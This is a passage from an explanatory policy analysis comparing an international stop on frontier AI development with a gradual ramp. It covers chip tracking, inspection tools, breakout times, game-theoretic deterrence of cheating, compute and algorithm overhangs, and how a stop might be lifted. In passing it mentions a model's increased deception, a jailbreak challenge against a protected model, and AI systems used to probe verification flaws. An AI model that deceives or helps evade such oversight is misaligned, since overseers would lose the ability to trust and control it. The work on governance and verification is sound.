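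Even felipecalerof accepts that a pause could be right if harm could jump suddenly as capability rises, or if there might be no reliable warning of it. A pause could also be right if time at higher capability levels is little more useful than time at lower ones, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete pause could provide enough time. A regulator who expects more surprises like the increased deception in GPT-6.1 Astra should hold capability at a lower level, even if the models there are less useful for research.

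## Which is easier to verify?

A full stop is easier to verify than a ramp in one respect, because an inspector needs to find only one prohibited training run to show a violation. A ramp allows some training, so the inspector has to establish how much took place, what it produced and which models helped.

### What an inspector must observe

The table lists what an inspector would have to establish under each of the main rules. The middle column follows Gan's list for his risk model, except in the row on MIRI's caps.

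| Rule | What the inspector must establish | An obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | No chip trains or improves a model | Disguise training as customer service |
| Pause, freed compute to safety | Capability research has stopped, and the safety chips do safety research | Label capability research as safety research |
| MIRI's training caps | How much computing each run uses, and by which methods | Train on undeclared chips |
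| Compute shares | How the company divides all its compute between uses | Misclassify part of it |
| Lag on research models | Which model the researchers use | Use a newer model unofficially |
| Risk ceiling | The probability of catastrophe | Mislead the assessors |

A pause in which every chip is used to serve customers is the simplest to check, because no model's weights should change. Companies could register a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if even one weight does, and inspectors could confirm that the models in service matched their fingerprints. Inspectors couldn't use the fingerprints to detect a hidden model, so they would also have to account for the chips.

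A full stop that lets companies use the freed chips for safety research does more for safety, but it is much less simple to verify, because inspectors would again have to tell that research apart from capability research.

If a ramp limits the share of compute used for capability research, inspectors have to measure totals. When a company with a million chips may use 50,000 for this research, they have to notice if it uses 60,000. It is easier to notice 10,000 chips in use under a stop, when there should be none. But the same amount of cheating achieves more under a stop. Suppose, as Gan does, that research speed grows with the square root of compute and that a company at full speed uses half its chips for capability research. A company that secretly used 5% of its chips during a stop would do capability research at 32% of full speed. If a ramp already permitted 5%, secretly using another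 5% would raise the speed only from 32% to 45%.

To verify the lag on research models, inspectors could check dated fingerprints to see when each model finished training and company records to see which model handled each request. A researcher could still ask a newer model for help through a personal subscription, since customers would probably have it first. Inspectors would miss some of this use, but thousands of AI agents running experiments would be much harder to hide.

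A risk ceiling depends on assessors' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and two governments that distrust each other might never agree on those estimates. International agreements will probably have to rely on things both sides can count, such as chips and training runs. Each country could still apply subtler rules to its own companies, because a domestic regulator can demand records and question staff.

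### Where the line blurs

A large training run normally uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data while adjusting one model, whereas chips serving customers can work in much smaller groups. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips limited this way could still serve customers but could not do large-scale training efficiently.

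Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction. The model uses much of the computing to attempt tasks, which involves the same operations as answering customers. The developer then uses the scored attempts to adjust the model's weights. Suppose the attempts take 90% of the computing in a run. A company could run them on chips that appeared to serve customers, and would need fast connections only for the other 10%. An inspector would see what looked like ordinary use on most of the chips, and would have to find the smaller group that was changing the weights.

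Research ideas are even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with common hardware could work on an alternative approach to AI. The paper proposes that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

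Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose a small group. If each member of a secret project had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 500 people would have about a 92% chance of being exposed within a year, and a project with 20 people about a 10% chance. A stop that bans research is therefore easiest to enforce against large training projects and hardest to enforce against the discoveries that would make those projects unnecessary.

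### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. They would have to register the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so a country could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

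New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow chips from the chip factories to the data centres. However, China is developing its own supply chain, so tracking may become harder.

Existing chips are harder to find. The MIRI team thinks that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Enforcing its own threshold of 16 would therefore depend heavily on sales records, domestic police and informants.

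If a government suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But approval requires consensus on the agreement's council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion but wouldn't reveal what was at the site. Both countries would keep using their own satellites and intelligence agencies, and the draft would forbid them to interfere with each other's monitoring.

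*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a more basic problem, which is that negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A government can show inspectors that a declared data centre follows the rules, but it cannot prove that it has no undeclared ones.

Plan A would leave some chips untracked. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, the two governments would track 98.5% of chips at audited "whitesites". Nobody has built this system, so there is no record of inspectors achieving that figure. The plan also assumes it will take about ten years before cheating with untrackable chips becomes feasible.

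As Scher and colleagues point out, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion. If a country had 33 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be about 500,000, the size of the covert project that the AI Futures Project considered. At the efficiency MIRI assumes for small clusters, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. One such run might not be dangerous, since dozens of existing models already exceed the limit, but the owner could do thousands of them or a single enormous run. But to keep each site below 10,000 chips, the owner would need at least 50 hidden sites, each with its own power supply and staff.

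### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. The tools for this range from ordinary cameras to hardware still in development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments gave inspectors access. The inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none left the building.

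| Tool | What it could reveal | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, with access |
| Power, heat and network readings | Roughly what kind of work the chips do | Usable now, but reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use |
| Repeating a sample of declared jobs | Whether the operator reported its work honestly | Needs development and testing |
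| Monitoring devices in the chips | What remote chips are doing | Two to five years for secure versions |
| Evaluators inside companies | Which models researchers use, and for what | Early trials |
| Whistleblower channels | Hidden sites, runs and research | Governments could open them now |

An inspector could distinguish training from ordinary use fairly well by repeating the jobs an operator declares. With the exact model, its software and a customer's request, the inspector should be able to reproduce the answer. If the results did not match, the operator would have to explain what the chips had been doing. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the operator has to run its software so that its results are repeatable, and the method cannot detect work on undeclared chips.

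Estimates of when better tools will be ready differ. The summary of Plan A gives one to two years for the verification technology. The MIRI team cites a 2024 estimate of two to five years for chip mechanisms that would resist a capable state, and in November 2025 it knew of no significant progress since then. It thinks engineers could add monitoring devices to existing chips in one to two years if governments had already located the chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build prototypes, test facilities and one fully verifiable data centre. These recommendations are sensible, and they indicate that much of the technology has yet to be demonstrated.

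People would have to do much of the work until then. For a sense of scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world. People inspecting AI would also need to understand software that changes every few weeks. Companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal trade secrets or military data. MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, which may be necessary to get a treaty signed but could make a military data centre the best place to cheat.

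Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and offer them and their families asylum. On-site evaluators could help too, especially under a ramp, because they can ask researchers why they are running an experiment. OpenAI's embedded assessors are an early version of this, though they work for a company that admitted them voluntarily and have no treaty to enforce.

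Governments also have to decide how to respond to good evidence. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that it is only half a deal because it details how governments would see all the computing but not how they would decide what to do. A stop needs fewer such decisions while it lasts. If inspectors find a large, unauthorised training run, governments can call it a violation without first agreeing how dangerous the new model is.

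### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to a dangerous system. The term is familiar from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at least a year away from enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond. Governments therefore need to be able to discover and stop cheating within the breakout time, but inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible.

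A ramp shortens this time as it proceeds, because the permitted models get closer to the dangerous ones and do research faster. The table applies the equations of Gan's risk model to a violator that wants a top-expert-dominating AI and has as many research chips as the leading company. The violator begins 30 months after the Automated Coder. By then, a five-year ramp of 20 equal steps would have brought capability halfway up the range, while a stop would have kept it at the bottom.

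| Chips the violator uses | Breakout from a stop | Breakout from the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| All its research chips, doubling in number every six months | 4.8 months | 1.3 months |
| All its research chips, fixed at their original number | 32 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.5% of its original research chips, in secret | About 22 years | About 5 years |

In each case, the stop gives governments about four times as long to respond. But growth in computing power matters even more than the choice between a ramp and a stop, since a stop with rapidly growing computing power leaves less time than a ramp with a fixed supply. Counting chips is worthwhile even if a country can hide a few, as the long times in the bottom row show. These times hold only if the hidden stock doesn't grow and nobody finds a much more efficient method, and either condition could fail over such a long period.

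A breakout of 1.3 months would be over before governments next updated a 90-day register, so inspectors would have to watch the chips continuously, as MIRI's draft requires. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They rejected this because they thought monitoring would work and destroying the chips would deprive people of too many benefits of existing AI.

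### Agreements have a clock

In the table's top row, growing computing power shortens the breakout time even though the permitted models haven't changed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how this would affect an agreement between a leading country and one six months behind it.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simplified version where its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

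*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

Here *G* is the capability gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month.

Now suppose both countries pause. The gap stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would still need 12 months to catch up. If it complied for a year first, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader would have to discover the violation and respond within that time.

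Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough inspection. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, while the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both countries race again, each getting 1.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because the cheat's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. With 12 months to respond, inspections are enough to deter cheating if they would find a secret programme after 31 months on average. With only 5.7 months, they would need to find it after 15 months on average.

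Faster detection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than that for inspection. At the price Gan assumes, deterring cheating is worth the cost only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which holds until month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. The table shows how this cutoff moves when one assumption changes.

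| Assumption | Last month in which governments would support the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | They would never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and doesn't rely on copying | They would never start |

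With cheaper inspection, the agreement could last almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. Agreement is hardest between near-equal rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, so an agreement with it could start only if inspection were much cheaper.

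Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He says that no evidence guides estimates of how much countries value survival and control. Nobody knows what it would cost to monitor a real agreement. His figure also covers only the resources that inspection uses, not the secrets that inspectors might learn, so a military power could lose much more than the figure suggests.

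A government might also want more than a 32% chance of catching a violation. Gan's example relies on rulers calculating that cheating isn't worth the risk, and a ruler who cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of violations at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much inspection, and they would pay for it only if the price were below 30% of the one Gan assumes.

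The result also depends on what a cheat gains by overtaking a rival. In Gan's model, a follower that worked secretly throughout the 36-month pause would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach top-expert AI first after restarting. So the shrinking catch-up time matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to launch a devastating cyberattack.

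The threat to restart must be believable too. If a race carried the 80% risk of catastrophe that Gan calculates for his main scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race in response. A race would become safe enough for the threat to deter anyone only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 inspection would be too burdensome. An agreement might therefore be fragile at the beginning as well as the end.

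Gan models a pause, but a secret programme would probably advance faster under a ramp, where it would benefit from better models as well as more chips. Governments could slow such a programme under either regime by limiting chip production, and MIRI's draft would let them do so for this reason. But limiting production would also limit safety research, because a growing supply of chips lets frozen models do much more of it.

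Counting chips also helps. Gan's cheat resumes its usual research programme, but inspectors might limit it to the chips it had hidden. If those were 1.5% of its usual research chips, its own research would run at about 12% of normal speed. By the formula above, it would then take about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, if its computing power did not grow.

### Should companies publish all their research?

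Plan A would require companies to publish their methods in order to slow algorithmic progress, and this could also help with verification. Outsiders could try to reproduce a company's results from its published methods, and if its models were much better than those methods could explain, the company would probably be hiding something. Companies would also have less reason to hide a discovery if they had to disclose it before they could openly sell a product based on it. The critic who found no decision procedures in the AI Futures Project's plan is unsure how it would put this openness into practice, but supports broad public knowledge of how developers train AI. The critic argues that people cannot understand what is happening with AI unless its science is open and reproducible.

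But publication also spreads the methods. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most progress in AI had come from researchers giving their ideas away, citing the Google paper that introduced the transformer. He proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so each side could check on the other without revealing the methods to the rest of the world.

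Another participant asked what would happen if those laboratories found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could run it secretly with more chips than any outsider had. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared losing control enough to refuse to use the method even when nobody could catch it. The first reader replied that he would still prefer this to worldwide publication, but expected human extinction within three years in either case. He favors secrecy mainly because it would delay such a discovery, and secrecy does little to solve the verification problem afterwards.

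Publication makes hidden research easier to recognise, but it also helps a secret programme move faster, which could shorten the time available to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to about 15 months. Publishing everything would shorten it.

If dangerous systems continue to need huge numbers of chips, the benefits of publication probably outweigh this drawback, because inspectors can watch the chips and outsiders can help them interpret what they find. If a published method made a few hundred chips enough, inspectors would have to find clusters that MIRI considers close to the limit of detection. A stop that bans capability research mostly avoids the dispute, since there should be few new methods to publish. A ramp requires settling it at every step. Companies could reduce the danger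 by showing new methods to inspectors first and publishing them only after a review, but the inspectors would then have to recognise a dangerous idea before anyone had built a model with it.

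## What happens if the restraint breaks down or is lifted?

Governments that learn to inspect each other's chips may still fall out a few years later. Eli Lifland, the *AI 2040* planner who prefers Plan A to Plan S, estimates a 35% to 40% chance that the deal will decline within five years, with a wide margin of error. He divides this about equally between the agreement dissolving and it continuing in name but losing most of its effect, for instance because one side runs a large secret programme.

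If the risk is the same every year, it is about 8% to 10% a year, which makes the chance of decline 23% to 26% by year three and 58% to 64% by year ten. Plan A takes about ten years to get from the start of the deal to superintelligence, so by the estimate of one of its planners, the deal will probably decline first. At that rate, a halt meant to last 30 years would have a 5% to 8% chance of surviving intact.

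A constant rate of breakdown is a simplification. Gan's work on inspection suggests that a pause could be fragile at the beginning, and again later, once growing computing power has shortened the time it takes to cheat. Nobody has experience with AI agreements of this kind, so the closest evidence comes from other treaties.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight arms-control and environmental agreements. Some lasted for decades. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and North Korea is the only country to have left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But others lost some of their effect while still in force. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for many years. Russia suspended its participation in the New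 START nuclear treaty before it expired.

Given this record, Lifland's estimate looks somewhat pessimistic about whether an agreement would dissolve and more reasonable about whether it would lose its effect. But AI changes much faster than missiles did, and companies could make far more money if an agreement ended.

### A collapse in year three

The table compares where a ramp and two kinds of stop would leave the world if an agreement collapsed after three years and everyone started racing again. Where global computing power keeps growing, the table uses Plan A's rate of about fivefold a year, or roughly a hundredfold in three years.

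| | Ramp, chips growing | Stop, chips growing | Stop, chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research done by | Improving models, in growing numbers | The original models, in growing numbers | The original models, in fixed numbers |
| Best permitted model | Well above the starting level | At about the starting level | At about the starting level |
| Chips, compared with the start | About 100 times as many | About 100 times as many | The same number |
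| Known methods that nobody may use | Possibly many, if companies publish their research | Few, if a research ban works | Few, if a research ban works |
| Climb left to top-expert AI | Part of it | Nearly all of it | Nearly all of it |

The ramp probably leaves the most useful safety research, which is Lifland's main reason for preferring it, but it also leaves the least time to apply that research. In the earlier calculation of breakout times, a violator needed about a quarter as long to reach top-expert AI from a ramp as from a stop. Researchers can use the ramp's better models to study alignment, but a company can also use them to build stronger models.

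Freezing the chip stock makes it much less dangerous if the agreement collapses, but leaves fewer AI workers to do safety research in the meantime. Someone who expects an agreement to last should therefore worry less about growing chip stocks than someone who expects it to fail.

### Unused chips

An overhang is unused potential that builds up under restraint and allows a fast jump once the restraint ends. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with flammable structures. Plan A limits software progress just before an intelligence explosion but keeps adding computing power, which would make the explosion faster if the deal broke down.

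The size of the effect depends on how much extra chips speed up AI research. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor *C*, the speedup is therefore about:

*C*^0.7

A hundredfold increase by 2033 gives a speedup of about 25. Another hundredfold by 2040 raises it to about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

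The estimate for 2040 is hard to believe. A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some work has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it on the first day. If such waits make up a tenth of the original year, or about five weeks, and chips can speed up everything else, the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and just over five in 2040. Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power also gives a smaller effect. With no fixed waits, the explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even so, a few weeks is very little time for governments to react.

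Another commenter doubted that today's language models are close to causing an explosion, because they need slow retraining to learn difficult new skills. He still worried about the chips, because someone might discover a better kind of AI at an unpredictable time, and it would be much more dangerous in a world that already had enormous data centres to run it.

How much an overhang matters therefore depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly changes the risk. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion and the risk was only 10%, the extra chips could make things much worse. So Plan A is a better bet for people who are very pessimistic about the default path than for people who are moderately worried.

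Some supporters of a stop reply that a successful one would also end the growth of computing power, so there would be no overhang of chips. That would be a stricter stop than the one in MIRI's draft, which lets chip factories keep running but gives governments the option to restrict them. A reader of *AI 2040* suggested that China, the United States and its allies go further and destroy a large share of their existing chips, so that a race could not resume at full speed.

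If the supply of chips grew as fast under a stop as under a ramp, the stop would leave more unused potential, because a ramp uses some of the new computing power to build better models. Even so, a race that followed a stop would start from a safer level of capability. A government that expects an agreement to fail should therefore limit chips early under either policy, while there are fewer to give up.

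### Unused ideas

Unused algorithms can build up in the same way. Under Plan A, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. If the agreement collapses, anyone can start using all the forbidden methods at once.

Suppose better methods would normally make training three times as efficient each year. If researchers continued at that pace but nobody used the results, training could become 27 times as efficient after three years. If publication and regulation slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the unused gain would be about 3.4-fold. With a hundredfold increase in chips as well, effective compute would grow about 2,700-fold in the first case and 340-fold in the second.

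Forethought says a defector could gain a big advantage from the banned methods almost instantly. That is probably too strong, since the defector would still need to train a model, and methods that work in small experiments sometimes disappoint at large scale. But stored ideas are harder to get rid of than stored chips, because a government can bomb a data centre, while a published method stays available to every company and country with enough computing power to use it. As computing power spreads during the 2030s, more of them could start an intelligence explosion.

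A stop that bans research would leave fewer of these ideas, if the ban worked. Carlsmith considers such a ban the weakest part of international restraint, because governments could not easily verify that nobody was doing secret research. He cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a leader that had stopped advancing in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A pause could slow these efficiency gains by depriving researchers of chips for experiments, while automated research could speed them up.

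### Threatening to destroy the chips

Plan A's main answer to the overhang is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in a place such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its own in a place such as Canada, and its chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

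If this worked, it would remove most of the chips built during the agreement and leave each country with roughly the chips it had before, in storage. A race could then resume at about its original speed, with several more years of safety research to draw on.

The threat works only if a government can detect a violation quickly, can destroy the data centres quickly and is willing to do so. Forethought warns that taking days to do either could be too slow, but worries most about whether a government would act at all. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects the other to retaliate. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a violation, since the other side would probably destroy its data centres in return. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then could make up most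 of the economy.

China might have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If both lost everything except their stored chips, the American share would be 80% and the Chinese share 8%. Chinese leaders would have to destroy their own position to stop an American project that might already have copied its best model elsewhere.

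Forethought suggests that governments could give highly reliable AI systems the power to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That might make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. It would also mean trusting AI with this power under a plan meant to avoid trusting AI too early. Kyle Corbitt, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada on the grounds that it was an easy target for the United States.

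The alternative that Forethought tentatively favours is much like Plan A*. Governments would restrict chips first and let capability rise slowly through better software. Developers with few chips may then need more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. New methods could also leak to secret projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it favours starting with software mainly because governments could change course more easily. They could allow more chips later if software proved too dangerous, whereas countries that had built thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to tear them down.

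### Which restraint would last longer?

Lifland guesses that a stop would be more likely than a ramp to weaken over time. A ramp allows better AI, which could help people develop technologies that stabilise the agreement, such as more reliable inspection tools. He isn't confident about this, because advancing AI could also upset relations between countries. Forethought gives an example of the danger, in which a cheat has millions of expert-level AI systems look for flaws in the verification system. Forethought would require guardrails to stop AI systems worldwide from doing this, but a government already planning to cheat might remove them from its own copies.

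Plan A also argues that a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for. It proposes an agreement that allows continued progress and shares the benefits, and in its scenario rapid economic growth funds a rising dividend for American citizens. Existing models could still produce growth during a stop, but investors and people waiting for new medical treatments might grow more impatient each year. If the world seemed safe during the halt, it would also be easier to argue that the halt was unnecessary.

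A stop has a different advantage in that violations are easy to recognise. One of its supporters argued that crossing the line might weaken the deal. Under a controlled ramp, once governments have approved five stronger models, refusing the sixth depends on a technical judgement that rivals can dispute. A rule against training any new frontier model needs less interpretation, so a violation would be harder to excuse.

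Bans on human cloning and on editing inherited genes show that societies can hold back a technology for a long time, and some critics of an AI pause fear that it would never end. But these bans are weak evidence that a stop on AI would last, because few governments believe that cloning could decide a war or multiply their national income.

Carlsmith questions the common assumption that each country would cheat if it could get away with it. Suppose a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has a reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so holding back may be better even with no inspectors. An agreement between two such countries could last as long as each trusted the other. It would be in danger of collapsing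 if a new leader of either country thought the risk of extinction was close to zero.

On balance, Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts that it could do so for decades. If so, a stop needs to be considerably more durable than a ramp to have the same chance of reaching its goal, because Plan S takes much longer. For an equal chance of lasting long enough, a 20-year plan needs half the annual rate of breakdown of a ten-year plan.

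### Breaking the companies' momentum

The reader who wanted a stop of several years to break the AI companies' momentum thought Plan A's opening pause of about a year would be too short. A company can keep its research teams, data centres and investors through a one-year pause and start its next training run the day the pause ends. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, and the company immediately resumed developing frontier models.

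During a longer stop, some researchers might move to other work, and investors might begin to value companies for their earnings from existing models. Officials who had spent years refusing new training runs might also expect much better evidence before approving one. By contrast, a ramp keeps companies used to building stronger models and gives them more revenue to defend by the time serious warnings appear.

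This matters for one of the more hopeful arguments for Plan A. Nate Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Those leaders would have to switch when the companies were richer and more important than they are now. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and the lobbying against a shutdown would be much stronger.

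The length of a stop may matter less than whether companies know when it will end. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to expire can spend its last years preparing to speed up, and that everyone who wants to influence the decision can organise around the expiry date. A five-year halt with a fixed end could therefore preserve most of the momentum that companies would lose in a three-year halt with no end date set in advance.

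Relying on this effect would be a mistake, however. Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance that the deal declines within five years, and nobody knows how long the old habits take to fade. If the deal collapsed before those habits faded, the companies would resume with more chips and perhaps a stronger sense of having lost time.

### If only the leader stops

A country that stops alone has a much shorter deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, while MIRI estimates about six months.

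The United States could not safely use all of that time. In a simplified version of Gan's catch-up model, a leader that stood still for six months would lose about two-thirds of its lead, because the follower gains most from copying early on, when there is most to copy. The AI Futures Project says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but American officials would have to recognise this from outside China and then get their own companies to resume development.

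The overhang from such a short halt would be modest. If computing power doubled every six months, it would quadruple during a one-year halt. By the same rule as before, that would make an intelligence explosion about 2.6 times as fast. For this reason, the AI Futures Project considers destroying compute less important for domestic restraint than for an international deal.

A short halt can still leave a country worse off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause might use up the leader's advantage and the political will for a better pause, while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. It still argues that a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but that the gap between a simple slowdown and a well-managed one is larger. A leader that plans to stop alone should therefore decide beforehand what it will accomplish during the halt, such as securing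 its models against theft or getting China to join.

### Lifting a stop

Governments that intend to lift a stop one day need to agree on what would justify lifting it. Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of the agreements in Finke's survey sets out conditions under which its goal counts as achieved and the whole treaty ends. Their provisions for ending mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

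Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. A period without serious AI accidents is more informative, but it mainly shows that existing models are under control, and someone who wanted to prolong the stop could deliberately cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be the most accurate guide but much harder to measure.

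One of Finke's examples shows how a reasonable test can mislead. Developers paid people to try to get harmful answers from a protected model, and after about 3,000 hours nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a government had made the first result its condition for lifting a stop, it would have lifted the stop too soon.

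Finke therefore recommends starting the restrictions immediately and setting the conditions later. A new international organisation would spend the first five years working out conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The idea comes from the ozone treaties, which began with a commitment to research and added binding limits afterwards. If the countries could not agree after five years, they could extend the restrictions for two years or let them end.

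This gives an impatient country a lot of power, because it can end the restrictions by refusing every proposal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead keeps the limits in place by default. It has no end date, and either the United States or China can block a lasting change to the limits. That protects against lifting the stop too early, but a government that felt trapped would have more reason to cheat or leave.

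The two proposals also have different rules for leaving. Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts building one. In the version of MIRI's treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, *Article XV* requires a departing country to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The country would still face enforcement if it tried to build superintelligence. The MIRI rule would do far more to prevent a race, but a superpower that had decided to leave might ignore it.

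Carlsmith cautions against demanding something close to proof of safety before lifting a stop, because waiting carries other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The lower figure counts only other threats to humanity's survival, and the higher one also counts people who might die before superintelligence could save them. This would justify waiting several years if safety research was going well, but not waiting indefinitely after it had stalled. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so governments would have to judge whether researchers were still making important discoveries.

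Rival countries would find it harder to approve the first new model than a single country would. A domestic regulator can study a company's secret methods without passing them to its competitors. American officials would worry that an international body with Chinese staff would leak those methods, which could then help a secret Chinese project. Sharing everything would solve the trust problem, but America would lose its lead. Carlsmith doesn't have a full solution, though he suggests AI systems might help check safety cases without revealing the details.

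Even under good conditions, governments should not remove the whole limit at once. Suppose that by the end of a three-year stop there are 64 times as many chips as at the start, and unused methods that make training 27 times as efficient. Together, these would let effective compute rise about 1,700-fold, or almost 11 doublings. A developer with no limit could use much of that gain in its next model. If governments permitted one doubling every three months, the full rise would take about two years and eight months, and evaluators could examine a model after each doubling.

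Carlsmith similarly wants the restraints to apply again at each new level of capability, with the option to wait longer, rather than a single pause after which the "dam breaks" and the race resumes as before. As capability rises, governments would also have to keep counting chips and watching for better methods, and lower the limit on computing per model whenever a new method produced more capability from the same amount. Otherwise, a developer could stay within the limit and still advance several levels at once.
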